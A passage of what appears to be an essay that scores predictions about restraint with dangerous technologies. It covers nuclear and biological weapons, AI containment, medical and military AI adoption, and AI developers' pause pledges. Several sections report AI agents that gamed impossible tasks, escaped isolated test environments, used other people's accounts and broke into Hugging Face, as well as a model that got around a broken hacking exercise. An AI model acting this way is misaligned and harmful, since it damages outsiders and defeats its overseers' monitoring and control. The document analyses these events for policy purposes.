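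Kennedy's prediction is rated "wrong", although it was conditional. The test ban he won in August 1963 still allowed underground tests, and France and China refused to sign it, so he only partly succeeded. A judge who counted the treaty as a success would rate the prediction "still open", because it applied only if Kennedy failed. Snow's condition was more clearly met, because the arms race continued and China joined it.

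McNamara's forecast is rated "partly right" because China and Israel built weapons within the decade. India and South Africa did so later. The intelligence agencies' forecast counts as a prediction of caution because the agencies gave "self-imposed restraints" as one reason for it, though they also cited cost and lack of motive. The summit's statement is scored as a pledge, like the one on mirror life, and is rated "partly right" because the sponsoring academies also represented scientists in China, one of whom ignored it.

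| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. P. Snow, December 1960 | Nuclear bombs will go off within ten years if the arms race continues and spreads | "Certainty" | Limiting use | None | Wrong |
| Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, 1962 | India, Sweden, Israel and Canada will keep choosing not to build nuclear weapons | Not stated | Limiting use | About 25 years | Partly right |
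| Robert McNamara, February 1963 | At least eight more countries may get nuclear weapons within a decade | "May" (Yusuf's paraphrase) | Limiting use | About 25 years | Partly right |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | There may be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless efforts to stop the spread succeed | "There may be" | Limiting use | About 25 years | Wrong |
| US intelligence agencies, June 1963 | Six countries able to build nuclear weapons within a decade will probably not do so | "Unlikely" | Limiting use | About 25 years | Right |
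| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Eight more countries could get nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985 | "Could" (Yusuf's paraphrase) | Limiting use | About 25 years | Partly right |
| President Nixon, November 1969 | The United States will give up biological weapons | Not stated | Limiting use | None | Right |
| Soviet Union, April 1972 | It will not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons | "Never in any circumstances" | Keeping rules in force | At least 13 years | Wrong |
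| Richard Seed, December 1997 | He will clone a person before Congress can ban it | Not stated | Limiting use | Less than 1 year | Wrong |
| Panos Zavos and Severino Antinori, January 2001 | They will produce a cloned baby within about two years | "A matter of time" | Limiting use | Less than 1 year | Wrong |
| Organizers of the gene-editing summit, December 2015 | Scientists will not create children from edited embryos until it is safe and society broadly agrees | Not stated | Testing before use | Less than 1 year | Partly right |
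| Preventive, 2025 | It will find out whether embryo editing can be safe before trying it in people | Not stated | Testing before use | Less than 1 year | Still open |

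## Predictions that AI would be contained and tested

Long before anyone had built an AI system that could do much damage, people argued about whether developers would keep such a system in a *box*, a computer whose only link to the outside world was a few trained people who could read its answers. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* (2025), a common reply from skeptics around 2010 was that no developer would be foolish enough to let an AI act with few restrictions.

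Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and their argument looks stronger if their opponents sound naive. They were also recalling those opponents' views fifteen years later, without naming anyone who held them.

Published work at the time was more guarded. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that researchers should first create advanced AI inside simulated worlds, but he doubted that this would contain a superintelligence that tried to escape. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. These were proposals for developers rather than forecasts of what developers would do.

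In a 2015 survey of ideas for controlling advanced AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy predicted that oracles, AIs that could only give advice, were "likely to be released" because an AI that could act on its own would be more useful to its owners. One of their examples was stock trading, where algorithms already made decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they used to give a similar answer, that an AI buried under a dozen meters of concrete would be safe but nobody could use it to cure cancer. Yudkowsky once bet someone $20 that he could play a boxed AI and talk his way out, and he won. The bet tested whether containment would work, not whether developers would use it.

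### Pinker's culture of safety

Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), gave a fuller reason for confidence. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued as follows:

1. Advanced societies have a culture of safety. As people came to value human life more during the 20th century, governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and better designs.
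2. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have therefore fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the century.
3. AI is like any other technology. Engineers develop it gradually, test it before using it and keep adjusting it.
4. An AI could not seize power without help, because people would first have to give it control of "vast portions of the engineered world".
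5. It is therefore absurd to expect engineers to hand "total control of the physical world to untested machines" one morning.

The impressive accident figures support only part of this conclusion. Pinker measures the fall from a peak, when cars and factory machines were already killing many people, and engineers learned from counts of the dead and injured. The figures therefore show that people corrected technology after it did harm, not that they tested it beforehand. Accident statistics also leave out slow poisons such as leaded gasoline, which Americans burned for decades while their accident rates were falling.

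Pinker's conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. Neither a chatbot that searches the web nor an AI with an email account controls the physical world, so neither refutes him. But a claim this narrow is less reassuring. Suppose a company lets an AI draft its purchase orders, then send the small ones, then send all of them, then choose the suppliers. Each step might pass its tests, and nobody would ever hand over total control all at once, yet the company could end up unable to run without the AI. Pinker's third premise, that engineers develop technology gradually, is as consistent with this outcome as with the one he predicts.

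He also considered a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody could tamper with. His advice was "Don't build one."

### LeCun's jet engines

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument at a press event in Paris in June 2023, as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). He said AI would run in a data center that people could switch off, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

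In an interview with TIME that year, Yann LeCun mocked the idea that someone would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. TIME's editors added a note that aviation had become safe through trial and error that killed thousands of passengers.

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, supports both LeCun and the editors. Its makers tested it before it entered service in 1952. When one broke up in the air in January 1954, killing 35 people, the airline stopped flying its Comets. It resumed flights in March, before anyone knew the cause, and about two weeks later another broke up, killing 21. Investigators then traced the crashes to metal fatigue, which the makers' tests had not revealed.

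LeCun's rule also covers only the easy case, in which a company knows its AI would be catastrophic. The decision is harder for a company that sees a small chance of catastrophe and a large chance of profit. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", and OpenAI kept building AI. Like Kehoe's pledge on leaded gasoline, LeCun's rule doesn't specify who has to realize that the technology is unsafe, or how sure they must be. LeCun also told TIME that working at Meta colored his opinion "to some extent".

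### Pew's question about ethical AI

In the summer of 2020, Pew and Elon University asked experts whether most of the AI systems that organizations used in 2030 would follow ethical principles focused primarily on the public good. They published the results in June 2021. Of the 602 respondents, 68% said no and 32% said yes. Respondents chose to take part, as they had when Pew and Elon canvassed experts about privacy in 2013 and 2014.

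Many who said no thought that profit and the desire for control would matter more than ethics, or doubted that people could agree on what ethical AI would be. Some optimists argued, much like Pinker, that societies had always found ways to deal with the problems new technologies caused.

The answer will be hard to judge even in 2030, because it depends on the standard used. Most large AI companies have published ethical principles, which could count as success under a loose standard. A stricter test would involve checking whether a company ever gave up revenue because of its principles, and weighing the public good against every other purpose an AI system served.

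### How AI got access to the web

Companies gave AI access to the web earlier than even some critics thought. OpenAI had given a model internet access during training by 2021, although Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that AIs didn't get it at that stage. That December, OpenAI researchers described WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the live web to answer questions, during training and afterwards. It could only send queries to a search engine and follow links, so it couldn't, for instance, edit Wikipedia to support its own answers.

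The researchers judged GPT-3 far too weak to get around these limits, but said the burden of proof for giving models web access, even during training, should rise as they became more capable. OpenAI's own staff had therefore thought about the problem years before it became urgent.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that could search the web through Bing. Within ten days it had produced threats and declarations of love in long conversations, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. OpenAI was more careful with GPT-4, testing it for more than six months before releasing it that March. Before the release, the group that later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found it ineffective at doing so. Nine days after the release, OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT browse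 the web and run code, at first for a small number of users.

Other people were less careful. Within weeks, hobbyists had connected OpenAI's models to programs that let the models pursue goals on their own. One person told such a program to destroy humanity. It looked up information about weapons and posted on Twitter, but was too incompetent to do any harm.

By early 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were offering *AI agents*, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction. Some could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard or fill in forms on websites. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a coding agent, Codex, which had no internet access while it worked. Eighteen days later OpenAI let users turn on internet access, though it stayed off by default. A coding agent is less useful if it can't download software or read online documentation, so a company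 that keeps its agent offline has to turn down customers who want it to do those things.

The large companies generally tested their main models before release, as Pinker had expected, but there were exceptions. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, published no safety report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025.

### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI tried to contain some of its riskiest work. In July 2026 it ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking ability. It had reduced their tendency to refuse harmful requests in order to find out the most they could do. OpenAI (2026) said the test ran in "a highly isolated environment" without direct internet access.

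The agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most about 6% took part in the exchange, though many of the others may never have come across it. OpenAI says the agents also used other people's accounts on four online services.

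The trouble usually began when OpenAI unknowingly gave agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and the attack grew out of their attempts. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR concluded that they seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to seize power, but they entered the systems of people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

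OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity, and Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped it on their own systems. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work in its offices for six days. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report, a power similar to Ethyl's veto over the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded gasoline. Unlike the bureau, METR disclosed this arrangement to readers and said that, apart from the omissions it flagged, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. But METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it said were often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its investigation did not cover earlier incidents in OpenAI's training.

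There were warnings before the 2026 break-in. In September 2024, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, when a hacking exercise was broken and could not be solved as intended, had gained access to the system running the exercise and got the answer there. The 2026 incident also started with an impossible task, but it was larger. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the break-in that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

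The break-in exposes a gap in the arguments of Pinker and LeCun, who both treated testing as the safe stage before use. A test flight puts a few pilots at risk, but no passengers. The AI agents in the July 2026 break-in damaged outsiders during the test itself, and the more capable of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Developers of AI that can act on its own may need to show that a test is safe before running it.

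### The containment rules that followed

OpenAI immediately restricted research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admitted that the company had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools, concentrating instead on those it considered riskiest. OpenAI now required monitoring for all such training and testing of its more capable models, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also required stronger isolation, and said the changes had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, including a two-week pause in some training. These measures count as real restraint under the definition used for the earlier technologies.

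Containment failed on September 20, when a configuration error let a model reach the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. On October 23 OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The company cited the current limits of alignment research (work on making AI behave as people intend), monitoring and internet security, as summarized in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

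OpenAI had already tested the new restrictions by having its strongest models try to break out, and some had escaped their isolated environments. It repaired the weaknesses they found and said its monitoring now caught every escape attempt, but acknowledged that future models might find other weaknesses. Kitson also reports that complete isolation was not yet feasible, because some monitoring and testing still needed outside connections. Anthropic had recently cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

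On November 18 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules for research, internal use and release. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

These rules cover models in development. Customers can still use released models to browse the web and run code. OpenAI has therefore adopted the kind of box people proposed around 2010, but only for models it has not yet released.

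### Did precautions grow with capability?

Defenders of the companies can reply that early models such as GPT-3 were too weak to need containment, and that precautions grew as the models improved. On this view, the people who expected containment were right about dangerous AI, and their prediction didn't apply to the chatbots of 2023 because those weren't dangerous enough.

The dates support this reply for the early years. The WebGPT researchers made the argument in 2021, before they needed it as an excuse, and the tests of GPT-4 in 2023 gave them some evidence. No chatbot with web access is known to have caused anything in those years like the July 2026 break-in. The precautions also grew. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk and was strengthening its defenses against misuse.

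The reply does not hold for 2026. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for a model rated "High," but only a "Critical" rating also required them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might be Critical. The break-in had happened almost four weeks earlier, and the agents responsible had run on other models. Either OpenAI had set the threshold for safeguards during development too high, or it had measured its models' abilities too late.

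This weakness isn't unique to OpenAI. Developers learn how capable a model is by testing it, so a rule that adds protection only after a worrying result leaves the test less protected. A safer rule would assume that each new model is more dangerous than the last until testing shows otherwise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved toward such a rule in September 2026 by arguing that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it, although it described a full safety case as an aspiration.

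OpenAI still acted much faster than the makers of leaded gasoline. It announced stronger controls within weeks of the break-in and ended live internet access within about three months. But in the 22 months between its 2024 warning and the break-in, its models had gone from getting around one broken exercise to breaking into another company.

### Scorecard

The lag runs from September 2024, when OpenAI disclosed that a model had got around the limits of a test, to October 2026, when OpenAI took its most advanced training offline. Predictions about events that have not happened, such as handing over total control, have no lag. Pew's question also has none, because it was not about a particular harm.

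The claim that nobody would be dumb enough to let AI out of its box gets no score, because the main sources for it are critics who recall it without saying who made it. Pinker's essay contains two predictions, a general one about testing and one about total control. The first is "partly right", because most large developers tested their models before release but some hobbyists did not. The second is "still open".

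LeCun's prediction is also "still open", because no major developer has concluded that human-level AI can't be made safe. Developers responded to the evidence of 2026 by improving their safeguards, which LeCun's comparison with jets allows for. A critic could still argue that they have already seen enough evidence to conclude that such AI can't be made safe.

The WebGPT paper described what should happen, but its researchers worked for OpenAI, which would have to do it, so their statement counts as a pledge. That pledge is rated "partly right" because OpenAI demanded more evidence before releasing its later models but left gaps in its monitoring of models in training. OpenAI's 2025 promise about Critical models is rated "right" because it had imposed stricter safeguards on Astra by August 18, though the escape in September raises doubts about how well it protected its research environment.

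| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, 2015 | Owners will turn AIs that only answer questions into AIs that act on their own | "Likely" | Limiting use | About 2 years | Right |
| Steven Pinker, 2019 | Developers will test AI before using it | Not stated | Testing before use | None | Partly right |
| Steven Pinker, 2019 | Engineers will not suddenly give untested machines total control of the physical world | Not stated | Testing before use | None | Still open |
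| 68% of Pew's respondents, 2020 | Most AI systems will not follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030 | Not stated | Limiting use | None | Still open |
| 32% of Pew's respondents, 2020 | Most AI systems will follow such principles by 2030 | Not stated | Limiting use | None | Still open |
| OpenAI's WebGPT researchers, December 2021 | More capable models will have to meet a higher burden of proof before getting web access | Not stated | Testing before use | About 2 years | Partly right |
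| Yann LeCun, June 2023 | People will not build advanced AI if they realize it is unsafe | "You just don't build it" | Stopping on evidence of harm | None | Still open |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It will require safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold | Not stated | Limiting use | About 2 years | Right |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | It will train its most advanced models without live internet access until it has stronger security | Not stated | Keeping rules in force | About 2 years | Still open |

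## Predictions that hospitals, armies and firms would adopt AI slowly

Once developers release an AI system, other organizations decide how far to rely on it. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted that organizations would be slow to rely on AI wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades.

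The essay separates four steps. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which use grows, and it may require new laws and new ways of organizing work. Hypothetically, a laboratory might spend a month training a model to read X-rays, a company two years making it a product, and doctors ten more years settling who is responsible for its mistakes.

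Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They gave safety as a major reason, since complex models are hard to test for every situation, and predicted that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". But the old methods are also cheap, familiar and easy to explain, so their continued use is weak evidence of caution.

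### Epic's sepsis tool

Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. It came from Epic, whose medical records software serves more than half of American patients. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital patients, of whom 2,552 had sepsis. According to figures in the AI Incident Database, the tool raised an alert for 843 of those with sepsis, missing two thirds. It issued 6,971 alerts, and 88% were false alarms. About 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

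Epic's sepsis tool had performed much better in the company's own tests. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. When researchers used only data from before any treatment or tests, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

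Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why complex models spread slowly, but the tool's history also counts against their forecast. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and other providers had adopted it since 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review it first, and nobody was monitoring its performance across hospitals. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so the tool was far from universal, but some hospitals had relied on it for years before the first credible independent test, the Michigan study, came out in 2021.

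### Caution, cost, fit and habit

Slow adoption is evidence of caution only if risk causes the delay. One test is whether an organization would start using a tool promptly if it were proved safe. For self-driving cars the answer is probably yes. Developers spent two decades on them because they could not put many on the road until they drove reliably.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that the productivity gains from electric motors in factories took nearly 40 years to appear, mainly because owners had to redesign their factories around production lines. Lost revenue can also delay adoption. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu point out that a hospital that earns a fee for each procedure can lose money on AI that makes procedures unnecessary. The programmer Kent Beck argues in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify* that people take up an innovation when they see others like themselves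 using it, rather than after a technical analysis.

Kapoor's forecast, *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation*, was accurate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in a US Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026, only 18% of firms used AI in any part of their business, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer functions. But many of the other firms may have had no use for AI, so the forecast's success is weak evidence that firms were cautious.

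### Medicine

The supply of medical AI has grown rapidly despite regulation. By IntuitionLabs' count, the FDA authorized 226 AI-enabled devices in 2023, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. Youn found 1,430 on the agency's list in March 2026.

Most of these devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a maker to show that a product resembles one already on sale, not that it helps patients. In a census of 1,357 authorized devices described by the medical reference service epocrates, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which sets out its plan in advance and then follows patients. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes that patients experience directly, such as death or readmission to the hospital. Some devices may not need such a trial, because software that measures a heart on a scan can be checked against a specialist's measurements. But RAPS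 (2025), an organization for regulatory professionals, reported that the makers of almost a quarter of 903 devices had done no clinical performance study.

An authorized device may also go unused, so approvals are a poor measure of adoption. Hospitals' own figures suggest wide use. According to the newsletter *The deployment has already happened*, CommonSpirit Health runs about 250 AI tools across more than 150 hospitals, and Kaiser Permanente has put AI scribes in 40 hospitals to draft notes from doctors' conversations with patients.

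Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this kind of evidence in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Most American doctors said they used AI, but often for chores like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The guide credits malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation with preventing irresponsible use. These figures predate the much stronger models of 2026, so the share may have risen.

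Christian Wernz, a data scientist at a hospital system, agrees that caution slows medical AI but argues in *Healthcare's Slow AI Adoption and Safety Mindset Are Costing Lives* that it does harm. Radiology doesn't fit either account well. A missed tumor can be fatal, yet about three quarters of the authorized AI devices are for radiology. The supply of ready-made digital images probably matters more than the level of danger. Caution in medicine seems to affect who makes the final decision more than whether a hospital buys the software.

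Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies are more careful when people can quickly blame a failure on the product, as with cars and airlines. The harm from a missed sepsis alert is hard to trace, more like the harms of social media, because a very sick patient might have died anyway.

### Maven and the Pentagon

The 2025 essay excluded military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Several of the essay's reasons for expecting caution would not apply to military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to regulate AI because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, but a targeting error usually kills people in another country. Also, no outside agency like the FDA approves a military's software.

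The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. The next year, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract, but other companies carried on the work, and the system now runs on Palantir software. In November 2026, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28 that year. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds, but many teams could have worked at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent checking each target.

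One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. All of these accounts could be true. A person may have approved the target from old information, and the software may have made it easier to approve many targets quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a human who has to approve every decision often becomes a "rubber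 stamp".

The Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't cover software that only suggests targets.

Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, limits that Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) calls the company's "red lines". The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two conflicting rulings. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's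 speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits counts as restraint because the company lost something by refusing. The government's position leaves the Pentagon bound mainly by the law and by internal rules it can rewrite. That position does not prove that the government planned either of the uses Anthropic feared, since officials may simply not want a supplier to set military policy.

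### Software firms

Programmers can usually undo a mistake, and few regulators supervise them, so the essay's argument about safety gives less reason to expect them to adopt AI slowly. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the need to adapt to AI was reaching software engineers and AI researchers first.

Many programmers let AI agents work without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for problems. Narayanan and Kapoor count this kind of monitoring as human control.

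Some projects now move too fast for anyone to read the code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it converted about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. Reading all of the original code in that time would have required reading about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day.

The results so far are not obviously bad. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a firm can't reverse a faulty change until it notices the fault, and a security flaw can stay hidden for years.

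MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that other steps limit AI's effects. Careful review may be one of those steps, but so may deciding what to build and finding customers.

### Updates and critics

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main forecast but said more clearly what would overturn it. In the 2025 guide, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself. In his keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organizational change to set the pace, and announced a research group that would measure it. They also criticized resistance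 to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, so they don't regard all slow adoption as sensible caution.

Some critics dispute that adoption is slow. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures count occasional users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Neither side's figures separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, so they cannot show whether the forecast about high-consequence tasks was right.

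The journalist Derek Thompson discussed the same essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepts its account of the economy but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because new abilities can surprise even the developers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about slow diffusion was never meant to cover misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its habits. This seriously limits how reassuring the forecast is, because a criminal could start using an AI the day it comes out, even if a hospital takes ten years to trust it.

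*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that would not show that AI resembles past technologies. This seems right, because cost and habit could slow the spread of an exceptionally dangerous technology as well as an ordinary one.

### Scorecard

For medicine, the lag starts in 2021 with the Michigan study and has not ended, because most devices still reach patients without a registered prospective trial. For the military, it starts with the Minab strike. The forecast about companies was not about a particular harm, so it has no lag.

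The forecast for medicine is rated "partly right". Few doctors were known to consult AI about diagnoses, but hospitals have widely adopted other tools that affect treatment, often with little testing. The Pentagon's rule, scored as a pledge, is "still open" because the public does not know how much judgment people exercised over the targets in Iran. The forecast about companies is also "still open" because errors in code that nobody has read may take years to appear. Kapoor's forecast for 2025 is not scored because it was about slowness in general rather than caution.

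| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, April 2025 | Safety concerns and regulation will keep AI's spread slow in high-consequence tasks such as medicine | "The median outcome" | Limiting use | About 5 years so far | Partly right |
| US Department of Defense, January 2023 | Its weapons will allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Not stated | Limiting use | Less than 1 year so far | Still open |
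| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, April 2025 | Companies will keep people in control of AI because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to pay | "The median outcome" | Limiting use | None | Still open |

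## Promises to slow or stop AI development

The developer of an AI system decides whether to build it, before hospitals or armies choose how far to rely on it. Several AI companies have published policies pledging to slow or stop development under certain conditions. Because the companies also publish their revisions, anyone can check whether these pledges weakened as the technology became more powerful.

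### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone using AI to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

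Each level called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet safeguard. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to a British proposal for such policies, calls this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

Anthropic addressed competition in a footnote, writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the second version, of October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent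 protection. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It turned some of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises delays only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, and only in some circumstances.

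| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

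Anthropic dropped the promise for when competition would make it hardest to keep. If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals are taking similar risks, it must explain this in a published risk report that its board and a separate trust must approve.

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also said governments had acted slowly and one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

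Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, describe another problem with the old policy. Crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to stop work, so the company had a reason not to admit crossing one. They also doubt that it would ever have paused, and conclude that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would break. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

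Anthropic had learned since 2023 that risk is hard to measure, but it had already considered the possibility of careless rivals in its first policy and mostly rejected it as an excuse. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company gave "heightened competition" as a reason for the change.

Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It has kept the ASL-3 safeguards it began using in May 2025. By then it had described some abilities that would call for a higher level, but according to Williams and Freund it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, and version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped them.

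### OpenAI and Google

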